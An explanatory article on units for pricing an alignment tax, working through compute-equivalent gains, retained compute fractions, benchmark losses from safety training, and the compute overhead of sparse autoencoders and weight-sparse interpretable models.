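# Units for Pricing an Alignment Tax: Compute Equivalents, Capability Lag, Inference Overhead and Lost Revenue

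## What an alignment tax is and what a unit for it must measure

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system built or run under a safety constraint, compared with the best alternative without that constraint. A safety constraint is any requirement a developer adopts for safety that limits how it trains, structures or runs a model. Examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, choosing an architecture whose inner workings people can read, and running a second model that screens every answer. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum that discusses AI alignment, warn that the word "tax" can mislead by suggesting money, since the term also covers developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance. They describe two limiting cases. With no tax, the aligned system does everything the unaligned one would, so nobody has a reason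 to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. They expect real cases to fall in between, so the size of the tax and the unit used to state it both matter.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on the subject credit the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, which the reference list of the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to the Effective Altruism Global conference of April 2020. The same list includes an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, from February 2017, whose title already names one form of the cost: *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.)

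Christiano distinguished two responses to an alignment tax. The first is to pay it, meaning that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Contributors to the EA Forum include in this response persuading single actors and helping groups to coordinate so that no member has to pay alone. The second is to reduce the tax until developers would willingly bear what remains, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align ahead of the rest or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Both responses require measuring the tax, because a company asked to pay needs to know how much, and anyone who claims to have cut the tax has to show what was reduced and by how much.

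The term soon reached machine-learning papers. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested language models on Python programming with and without a prompt that steered them towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) did noticeably better, so for them the tax was negative. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), defines the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model" and uses the phrase for drops in performance. It also calls the cost of increasing alignment modest relative to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The first cost is measured in test scores and the second in training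 effort, so a low figure for one does not show that the other is low.

### Compute, scaling laws and the frontier

Several of the units are based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computation takes. A developer uses training compute once, to produce a model, and inference compute every time someone uses the model. More of either can improve performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers continue to train larger and better models and also let models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. It calls the second approach "inference-time scaling" and reports especially large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science.

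A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss or score to its training compute. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. As Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, summarises the earlier research, loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and some of the trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. In symbols, with C for training compute,

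L(C) = a · C^(−b),

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Suppose for illustration that b is 0.05. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only about 3.4 percent. Read in the other direction, the same curve shows what a small loss of quality amounts to: if a safety constraint leaves a model's loss 1 percent worse, the unconstrained recipe could have reached that worse loss with about 18 percent less compute. A difference that looks negligible in one unit is nearly a fifth of the training budget in another.

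The frontier is the set of most capable models available at a given date, and the baseline is the unconstrained model or recipe against which the tax is measured. Both change over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that better hardware lowers the price of compute and better algorithms achieve more with the same amount, so the cost of training a model to any given performance falls. A baseline therefore needs a date. A constrained model that performs as well as one trained with last year's best recipe has no tax against that recipe, but may have a large one against this year's.

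### Three ways of sorting the costs

Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, set out the taxonomy closest to a developer's accounts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the capability a pretrained model loses when it is aligned. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. For InstructGPT, Leike roughly guesses that this was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and he thinks most of it did not depend on the model's size. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. That took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months for a later model, when the team could reuse its data and code. Leike doubts that this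 improvement will carry over to more capable models, which he expects to need different techniques once people struggle to judge their work.

Kokotajlo (2020), *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier drawn similar distinctions in terms of competition between AI systems. It compares a system with its rivals on how well it does the relevant tasks (performance-competitiveness), how much it costs to build and operate (cost-competitiveness), and how soon it can be ready (date-competitiveness). Kokotajlo's scenarios show why he separates the three. If one project's AI can improve itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. If AI agents take over the economy gradually, over decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and price and capability decide which system wins.

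Two months later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguished two kinds of competitiveness. A training procedure has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. The finished system has performance competitiveness if it would fill the economic niches for which people want advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later equates being competitive with not imposing too much alignment tax, and renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

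| Notion | What it concerns | Unit it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: performance tax | Ability that the aligned model lacks | Compute needed to win the ability back |
| Leike: development tax | Staff, human feedback and compute spent on aligning | Money, or training compute for the computing part |
| Leike: time-to-deployment tax | Wait between pretraining and release | Months |
| Kokotajlo: performance | Ability compared with rivals | Training compute at equal ability, or months behind the frontier |
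| Kokotajlo: cost | Expense of building and operating | Training compute, inference compute or money |
| Kokotajlo: date | How soon the system can exist | Months |
| Hubinger: training | Whether a team keeps its lead | Months of lead, and the compute that the procedure takes |
| Hubinger: performance | Whether the product meets demand | Revenue |

In the table, months measure both the delay before a release and the lag behind the best models. A developer can have either one without the other.

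Readers of Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* disputed whether so many categories were necessary. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, a participant whom others call Paul argued that one can nearly always trade performance against cost, so a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead", covers both. The reply was that the exchange rate depends on the contest. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a slow economic competition, but as much as cutting it to one percent in a strategic conflict where the best adviser wins. Another point in the thread was that spending 10 percent more on a technology is easy to picture, but nobody has a good idea of how to sensibly spend a thousand times more. One participant expected the cost of running a system, which Hubinger's training competitiveness leaves out, to matter much less than the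 cost of creating it for who controls the future. That is harder to assume now that developers gain so much by using more compute at the time of use.

### What a price has to fix

A figure for the tax means little without the baseline, the level of safety the developer achieved, and the task used to compare the two models. Canale includes these in his definitions by measuring the tax at a fixed safety level, either on a fixed set of capability tests or as the training compute equivalent to the drop in capability.

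In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how much the number changes when any of the three changes. They started from s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning. They then measured how often each version gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful prompts, and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader mathematics set (MATH500). The figures below are percentages.

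| Model | Harmful answers | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.70 | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 |
| Reasoning model | 60.40 | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 |
| With DirectRefusal | 0.80 | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 |
| With SafeChain | 30.80 | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 |

DirectRefusal lowers the average score by 30.91 points and SafeChain by 7.09. But SafeChain leaves a model that still answers harmfully about three times in ten, so it would be a mistake to call its tax four times smaller. The problem is clearer in the same paper's tests on two other reasoning models. On DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On LIMO32B, it lowered the score by eight points and harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so the developer would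 have lost capability without making the model safer.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of the tax. The SafeChain version scores 7 points lower than the reasoning model but more than 15 points higher than the model before reasoning training. The tax is defined relative to the best unconstrained alternative, so the reasoning model is the correct baseline here. A paper or a company may instead choose the baseline that makes its method look better, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell.

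The task that suffers most also differs between DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal lowers scores most on MATH500, by 43 points, while SafeChain lowers them least there, by 4 points, and most on AIME24, by 10. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so those 10 points are three problems, and a rerun might well give a different figure. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar spread. When the strength of alignment was raised, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but gained 5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama3.1-8B lost only 2 points on GSM8K after the same change. The paper describes the overall effect on reasoning as a slight decrease, which fits Llama3.1-8B much better than Qwen2.5-7B.

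### Why a lost benchmark point is not yet a price

Most machine-learning papers nonetheless report the tax as points lost on benchmarks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual form, which is the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the drop in reasoning performance and counts any gain as zero tax, whereas Leike's definition counts a gain as a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition, as performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". The bonus that Askell and colleagues found for large models is evidence against the loss being inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the trade-off as dependent on the training and evaluation protocol,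 and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without presuming a loss.

Benchmark points are easy to measure, and a drop in score does show that something was lost. But a unit for pricing the tax has to be something the developer could have used for another purpose, and benchmark points are not. The value of a point also varies between tests and within a single test, where the last few points before a perfect score may take far more compute to gain than the same number in the middle.

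Measuring the tax in benchmark points can hide the extra compute a developer uses to recover lost performance. Sun and colleagues describe replay, which mixes general training data into the safety stage so that the model forgets less. Replay recovers part of the score but uses more compute, and a table of scores would show only the improvement. Their own method avoids large-scale replay but still needs extra computation at intervals. The experiment of Huang and colleagues shows the opposite pattern. Safety training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight Nvidia H200 processors, so the tax measured in compute was almost zero. Yet the training reduced the reasoning model's average accuracy by nearly half in one case and about a ninth in the other.

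### Four units

Four units express the loss as something a developer could otherwise spend, sell or save. A compute multiplier is the factor of extra training compute that a constrained model needs to match the baseline. Researchers estimate it using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique. Capability lag is the number of months since frontier models were as capable as the constrained model is now. Inference overhead is the extra inference compute a constraint requires at equal quality, stated as a percentage or a factor. Leike proposed it as the more natural way to state a performance tax. Lost revenue is the income a developer forgoes because the constrained system sells for less, wins fewer customers or reaches them later.

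## Compute equivalents and how the multiplier is calculated

Training compute is the unit with the most developed method. Researchers devised that method to measure improvements, so applying it to a safety constraint means working in reverse, converting a loss of performance into an equivalent amount of compute.

### The case for compute as the common unit

Benchmarks do not share a scale. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, list accuracy, game points, Elo ratings, cross-entropy loss and the translation score BLEU among the units researchers use to report progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how a 10 percent gain in accuracy on a mathematics test compares with the same gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test, or with a 10 percent drop in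 perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Davidson and colleagues translate every gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They choose training compute because scaling-law research has found that it is strongly related to a model's general capabilities. Extra compute tends to help on many tasks at once, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. Past progress also supports the choice. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms. That wide range covers only text prediction, in a period that ended before developers began training models to reason at length. Still, if most past progress came from scaling,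 the compute behind a lost score is a fair first estimate of what the developer gave up.

Hernandez and Brown accept that institutions ultimately care about dollars, but counting operations excludes the effects of chip prices, competition between cloud providers and how fully the developer uses the hardware. All three affect the dollar cost of a training run. Better algorithms cut the operations needed to match ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, about tenfold over four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year. A tax stated in dollars would have changed by a similar amount for reasons unrelated to the safety constraint.

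Compute equivalents can mislead when a technique or constraint affects only one domain, because extra compute improves a model broadly. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique that raises one benchmark score as much as five times the compute would may be less useful overall than five times the compute. For a constraint, the compute equivalent can overstate the loss. If a data filter removes most of a model's virology knowledge, its score on a virology test may match that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, even though the filtered model performs as well as before on everything else.

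### Counting operations at equal performance

The method grew out of an older way of comparing algorithms. Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by how many operations it needs to sort a list, and they need no measure of quality because every correct algorithm produces the same sorted list. Neural networks vary in quality, so Hernandez and Brown held performance constant. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test images. They trained later architectures to that level and calculated the operations each needed by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. By 2019 the best architecture needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

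The result depends heavily on the accuracy target. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Lowering the target by 0.3 points reduces the estimate by almost a third because the last part of a training run uses a lot of compute for very little added accuracy. Any alignment tax calculated by matching a score exactly has the same weakness.

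They also estimated effective compute, which counts a more efficient recipe as additional compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and recipes became about 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, went further and used compute to measure performance. They studied agents that learn by trial and error, many of them in video games, where scores rise unevenly. In a shooting game called StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. The paper therefore defines an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute that any model in the same family would need to reach the same score.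 Intrinsic performance followed smooth curves that were not visible in the raw scores. Davidson and colleagues note that their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio of a model's intrinsic performance with a technique to its intrinsic performance without it.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that intrinsic performance, which is stated in units of compute, helps researchers decide how to divide a compute budget but, by definition, cannot show how well an agent will perform. The paper's own experiments therefore use a form of Elo rating. An alignment tax stated in compute has the same limit. A developer can use it to see what share of the budget a constraint has used up, but still has to look at the scores to learn which abilities have been lost.

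### The four steps

Davidson and colleagues used a four-step method to compare post-training enhancements, their term for techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as showing it worked examples or letting it search the web.

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
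3. Estimate the compute C' that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C'/C.

If the technique raises a model's performance to the level that the plain recipe reaches with five times the compute, the CEG is 5. A technique that doesn't change performance has a CEG of 1.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from step 3, because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained, whereas steps 1 and 2 are measurements. The method also assumes that both models are compute-optimal, meaning that no run using less compute would have reached the same score. If the larger plain model wastes compute, the technique looks better than it is. Davidson and colleagues first estimated a CEG of about 9 or more on several benchmarks for chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. That estimate relied on Google's PaLM models, the largest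 of which had too little training data for its size. When they used another family of models, seven of eight benchmarks gave figures between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05, because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. They attribute the drop partly to the better-trained models and partly to benchmarks that contained less mathematics.

They took every score from other papers rather than running their own experiments, and in two of 13 estimates the models they compared came from different families. They say they lack high confidence in any single CEG but consider the estimates informative in aggregate. This makes the results less useful for estimating the tax from one particular constraint, which requires an individual CEG.

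### Bounding and fitting

To carry out step 3 without training new models, Davidson and colleagues use two estimators. The more cautious one compares a small model that uses the technique with a larger model that scores lower without it. If the larger model used 20 times as much training compute, the CEG is greater than 20, because the plain recipe would need even more compute to match the small model. In one of their examples, a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a school mathematics problem and a second model, a "verifier", picks the most promising. With the verifier, a GPT-3 model of about 6 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG of verification on that benchmark is more than 26.

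This estimator assumes nothing about the shape of the scaling curve except that more compute does not make the plain model worse. It can also give an upper bound on the CEG. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers, did slightly worse at 62 billion parameters than plain PaLM at 540 billion on two of the easier benchmarks. The plain model had used nine times the compute, so the CEG on those benchmarks is below 9.

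The other estimator fits a curve. If the plain model's score rises by k points with every tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores p at compute C will score

p + k · log₁₀(C'/C)

at compute C'. Setting this equal to p* and solving gives

CEG = C'/C = 10^((p* − p)/k).

This yields a point estimate instead of a bound, but its accuracy depends on whether scores follow the straight line. Davidson and colleagues advise using it when plain models exist at three or more scales and the line fits them well. For Minerva, the two methods agree on the two easier benchmarks, where the bound was less than 9 and the fit gave 5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which puts the CEG above 67. The fit gave 1,700, and 1.2 million when Minerva also answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some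 of these figures implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear model does not capture the true curve. Estimating a CEG of 1,700 means extending the line to at least 25 times the compute of the largest plain model in the data, and nobody knows whether scores still follow it there.

Three months later, Ho and colleagues replaced the line through a few points with a statistical model of 231 language models. They used it to estimate the CEG of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They predicted the loss of a transformer and of an older architecture with equal parameters and data, then calculated how far they could shrink the transformer before the two losses matched. The transformer lowered the reducible part of the loss, the part that more training can remove, by only 4.6 percent, yet its estimated CEG was 7.2. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide even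 with 231 models, running from 3.3 to 45.7.

### Two calculations reworked

The first of the paper's calculations concerns how to train a verifier. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learns from whether the final answer of a solution was correct. Under process supervision, people mark each step of the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake no longer counts as good. Process supervision raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 percentage points. To translate those points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used two models trained with outcome supervision. One scored 52 percent. The other had used about 200 times more pretraining compute and scored 72 percent, so a factor of 200 bought 20 points. On a log-linear curve, 8 points cost

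200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8.3,

which they report as a CEG of about 8.

Each point on this benchmark is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(1/20), or about 1.3. If the true improvement was 7 points, the CEG falls to 6.4, and if it was 9 points, the CEG rises to 10.9. The calculation has the advantage of not extrapolating, because the improved score of about 60 percent lies between the two scores that define the line. The estimate still depends on how the curve bends between them.

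The other calculation does extrapolate. LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search, lets a model explore several courses of action, look at the results and return to the most promising one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning and looking things up, LATS scored 71. ReAct, a simpler method in which the model alternates between thinking and searching, scored 32. For the slope, Davidson and colleagues used scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, had published. With a plain prompt the two models were about 15 points apart. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had used ten times the compute, so the 39-point gain of LATS over ReAct is worth

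10^(39/15) = 10^2.6 ≈ 400.

They describe this estimate as very uncertain because only two data points support the line. Chen and colleagues also tested the same two models with chain-of-thought prompting and with ReAct, and the gap between the models' scores under either method could serve as the slope, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Prompting method used for the slope | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Points per tenfold compute | CEG of LATS |
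|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | about 430 (400 with the gap rounded to 15) |
| Chain of thought | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | about 200 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | about 4,800 |

The ReAct row is arguably the right one, since ReAct is the baseline that LATS improved on, and it gives a figure 12 times the published estimate. The estimate also depends on the assumed ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3.5's, because OpenAI had not disclosed either figure. If GPT-4 used 5 times the compute of GPT-3.5 instead of 10, the published calculation gives about 66, and if it used 20 times, about 2,400. No plain GPT-4 score in the table exceeds 45, so every row assumes that the line continues for at least another 26 points. The result supports little beyond the claim that LATS helps a great deal on HotpotQA.

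### Costs that the figure leaves out

The CEG measures only the benefit. Davidson and colleagues also report the one-off compute needed to adapt the model, as a share of its original training compute, and the inference cost afterwards, as a multiple of what it was before.

| Technique | CEG | One-off cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier picks from 100 solutions | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
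| Process supervision of the verifier | about 8 | about 0.001% | unchanged |
| LATS on programming problems | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 5 to more than 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

One-off cost and inference cost have separate columns because their importance depends on the use. Someone who wants to show once that a model can do a task cares about the one-off cost, since a single use costs little to run. A company that serves millions of people cares more about the inference cost. The verifier's gain of more than 26 is attractive for a single demonstration, but its inference cost may be too high for such a company.

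Neither cost column includes human labour. Process supervision appears to need almost no extra compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for it. At five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. The CEG could miss the whole cost of a safety constraint in this way, for example when a company employs experts to review training data. It also leaves out development costs, which Leike counts as a separate tax.

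A constraint can also be expensive without adding any training compute. If a developer runs a separate classifier over every answer and leaves the model unchanged, the training-compute multiplier is 1 and the whole tax is inference overhead.

### Turning the method round

The effect of a constraint can be measured by treating it as a technique that lowers the score. Steps 1 to 4 then give a number below 1, called the retained compute fraction. It is the share of the constrained model's training compute that the unconstrained baseline would have needed to reach the same performance. A fraction of 0.6 means the baseline would have matched the constrained model with 60 percent as much training compute.

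A developer who wants to catch up needs the compute multiplier, which scales up the constrained model instead of scaling down the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 60 with 10^25 FLOP, its score rises 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the constrained model scores 57 with the same 10^25 FLOP. The 3-point loss is worth a factor of

10^(3/15) = 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6.

The baseline would have reached 57 with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the retained fraction is 0.63. If the constrained model also gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, it needs 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 60. The multiplier is then 1.6, the reciprocal of 0.63.

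Suppose the constrained model gains only 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute. The retained fraction is still 0.63, because it depends only on the baseline's curve, but the constrained model now needs 10^(3/10), or 2.0, times the compute to gain 3 points. If its scores level off at 59, no amount of compute will bring it to 60, so the multiplier does not exist. The retained fraction is still 0.63 in that case.

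The difference is easiest to see on a chart with the score on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. Both numbers measure the horizontal gap between the two curves, but the retained fraction measures it at the constrained model's score, 57, and the multiplier measures it at the baseline's score, 60. They are inverses of each other only if the gap is the same at both scores. An article in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the same picture to explain software progress. A better recipe shifts the curve to the left, and a single factor describes the shift only if the curves are parallel. A single multiplier doesn't show whether the curves of real models stay parallel as scale changes.

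Published definitions measure different gaps. Davidson and colleagues measure the extra compute that the plain model needs to match the enhanced one, and point out that the compute an enhanced model saves at equal performance would be an equally valid definition. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits them with the concept but compares the compute of a baseline with that of an equally good, more efficient model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the gain a function of the baseline's compute, so any quoted multiplier is its value at one chosen point. For the constrained model that gains 10 points per tenfold compute, an article could correctly report a cost of either 1.6 or 2.0. The figure is ambiguous unless the article states which model the calculation scales up and from what compute.

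The slope matters at least as much as the direction. The next table applies the formula to several losses, assuming both curves have the same slope.

| Points lost | Baseline gains 5 points per tenfold compute | Gains 15 points | Gains 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 63 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Making up a 3-point loss takes 1.3 to 4 times the compute, depending on how quickly extra compute raises the score. The multiplier grows without limit as the gain from extra compute approaches zero. Because the loss is in the exponent, a small error in measuring it can change the multiplier substantially. With a slope of 15, a loss of 3 points, plus or minus 1, gives a multiplier between 1.4 and 1.8. At the same slope, one wrong answer on AIME24, which has 30 problems, would look like a 1.7-fold compute tax.

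The bounding estimator also works in reverse, without using the slope. In the toy case, suppose the developer has two smaller baseline models. One used half the constrained model's compute and scores 55.5, and the other used 80 percent of it and scores 58.5. The constrained model scores 57, so the retained fraction lies between 0.5 and 0.8. This range is wide, but finding it requires only two baseline models and the assumption that the curve rises. It gives no information about the multiplier. To bound that, the developer would have to train larger constrained models, and a company seldom trains a series of those before deciding to adopt the constraint.

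Davidson and colleagues' rules for choosing data also need changing. They generally kept the highest CEG among the pairs of models on each benchmark, which suits a study of how much a technique might add. For a constraint, the same rule would select the pair with the smallest loss and understate the tax. They also excluded benchmarks of fairness, alignment and safety as less related to capabilities, so a tax calculated by their rules still needs a separate statement of the safety level the developer achieved.

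Finally, the word "training" has become less precise since 2023. Davidson and colleagues assume that the extra compute goes into more pretraining. Developers now also use compute in a later stage that teaches models to reason, but according to the Gradient Updates article, there is too little public data on that use to establish a trend. An outsider can therefore estimate with some confidence how much extra pretraining compute would offset a constraint, but the tax is smaller than that estimate if the developer could recover the lost score with less compute in the later stage.

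## Interpretable, filtered and safety-trained models priced in compute

Few researchers have worked out a retained compute fraction or a compute multiplier for a safety constraint. The clearest cases are for interpretability (how well people can follow a model's inner workings) and training-data filtering. For safety training, readers must convert benchmark points into compute themselves, using assumptions that the papers don't supply.

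### GPT-4 seen through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity with a few features from a very large set. Researchers then try to interpret these features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. To see how much of GPT-4 the features captured, they replaced the activity at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The modified model's loss in predicting text matched that of a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a retained compute fraction of 0.1.

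Earlier work had scored autoencoders by "loss recovered". Researchers blank out the layer, which ruins the model's predictions, and then measure how much of the damage the reconstruction repairs. On that measure the same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent. Some invented numbers show how both figures can be true. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally and 10.0 with the layer blanked out. Recovering 98.2 percent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.144, about 7 percent worse than normal. On a scaling curve with the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the unmodified recipe reaches that loss with a quarter of the compute. Blanking out a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, so the paper proposes the compute figure instead.

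The 10 percent figure covers only one layer. Replacing every layer would probably degrade the model much more, since errors from early layers would carry into later reconstructions. The figure also excludes the compute for running the autoencoder and for training it on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI calculated the figure itself and has not published GPT-4's training compute.

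A fraction of 0.1 also doesn't mean that ten times the compute would make up the loss. A developer who tried this would train a larger language model, but Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, so an autoencoder of the same size would degrade the larger model more. Enlarging the autoencoder is the more natural remedy, but a figure stated as a share of GPT-4's pretraining compute doesn't include the compute needed to do that.

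Whether the 10 percent is an alignment tax is also debatable. A company can study GPT-4 through the autoencoder and keep serving the original model, so customers lose nothing and the company pays only for the autoencoder. The missing 90 percent becomes a tax if a company or regulator requires the deployed model to run through the readable features. Otherwise it measures how incomplete the autoencoder's explanation of the model is.

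### Models trained to be readable

A year later, another OpenAI team built the constraint into training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few enough connections that a person can hope to trace them.

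The team tested the models on 20 small choices in Python code, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they cut the model down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with ordinary non-zero weights and the same pretraining loss. One circuit had only 12 nodes and 9 connections. The researchers worked out three of the circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

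In a passage on limitations, the developers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability. The estimate is for small models trained only on Python. On the illustrative curve with exponent 0.05, a recipe that needs 100 times more compute has a loss 26 percent higher than a dense model trained with the same compute. At 1,000 times, the loss is 41 percent higher.

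Operation counts are meant to be independent of the chip, but a sparse model run on ordinary chips spends nearly all its multiplications on zeros, and the tax changes greatly depending on whether the count includes them. Software could skip the zeros, but it would then lose the use of the chip's fastest units. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units built for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros is worthwhile only when fewer than one weight in a hundred is non-zero. They argue that even a purpose-built chip could not close the gap, because the wiring that carries individual weights to the right place takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

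Other parts of the compute overhead look easier to reduce. The training procedure calculates updates for all the weights, although only a few are kept. It starts with a dense model and thins it out over the first half of the run, and many neurons end up inactive. The team sees considerable room for improvement in both the training method and the software. I therefore think the lower end of the range describes the method as it stood in 2025, while the hardware penalty is likely to last.

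The estimate also depends on how readable the model should be. Keeping fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding more weights in total while holding the non-zero number fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but takes more compute. The compute needed therefore varies with the degree of readability, and "100 to 1,000 times" covers only part of that range. The team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and considers it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. It hopes instead to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3.

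Another of its proposals is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states, so that a circuit found in the sparse model would help to explain the dense one. In two small tests, the team changed a feature in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, whose output shifted in the expected direction, though less sharply in the second test. The dense model loses no capability, so the tax is the compute needed for the sparse copy. The team suggests reducing that compute by limiting the copy to a narrow and important range of behaviour, such as deception.

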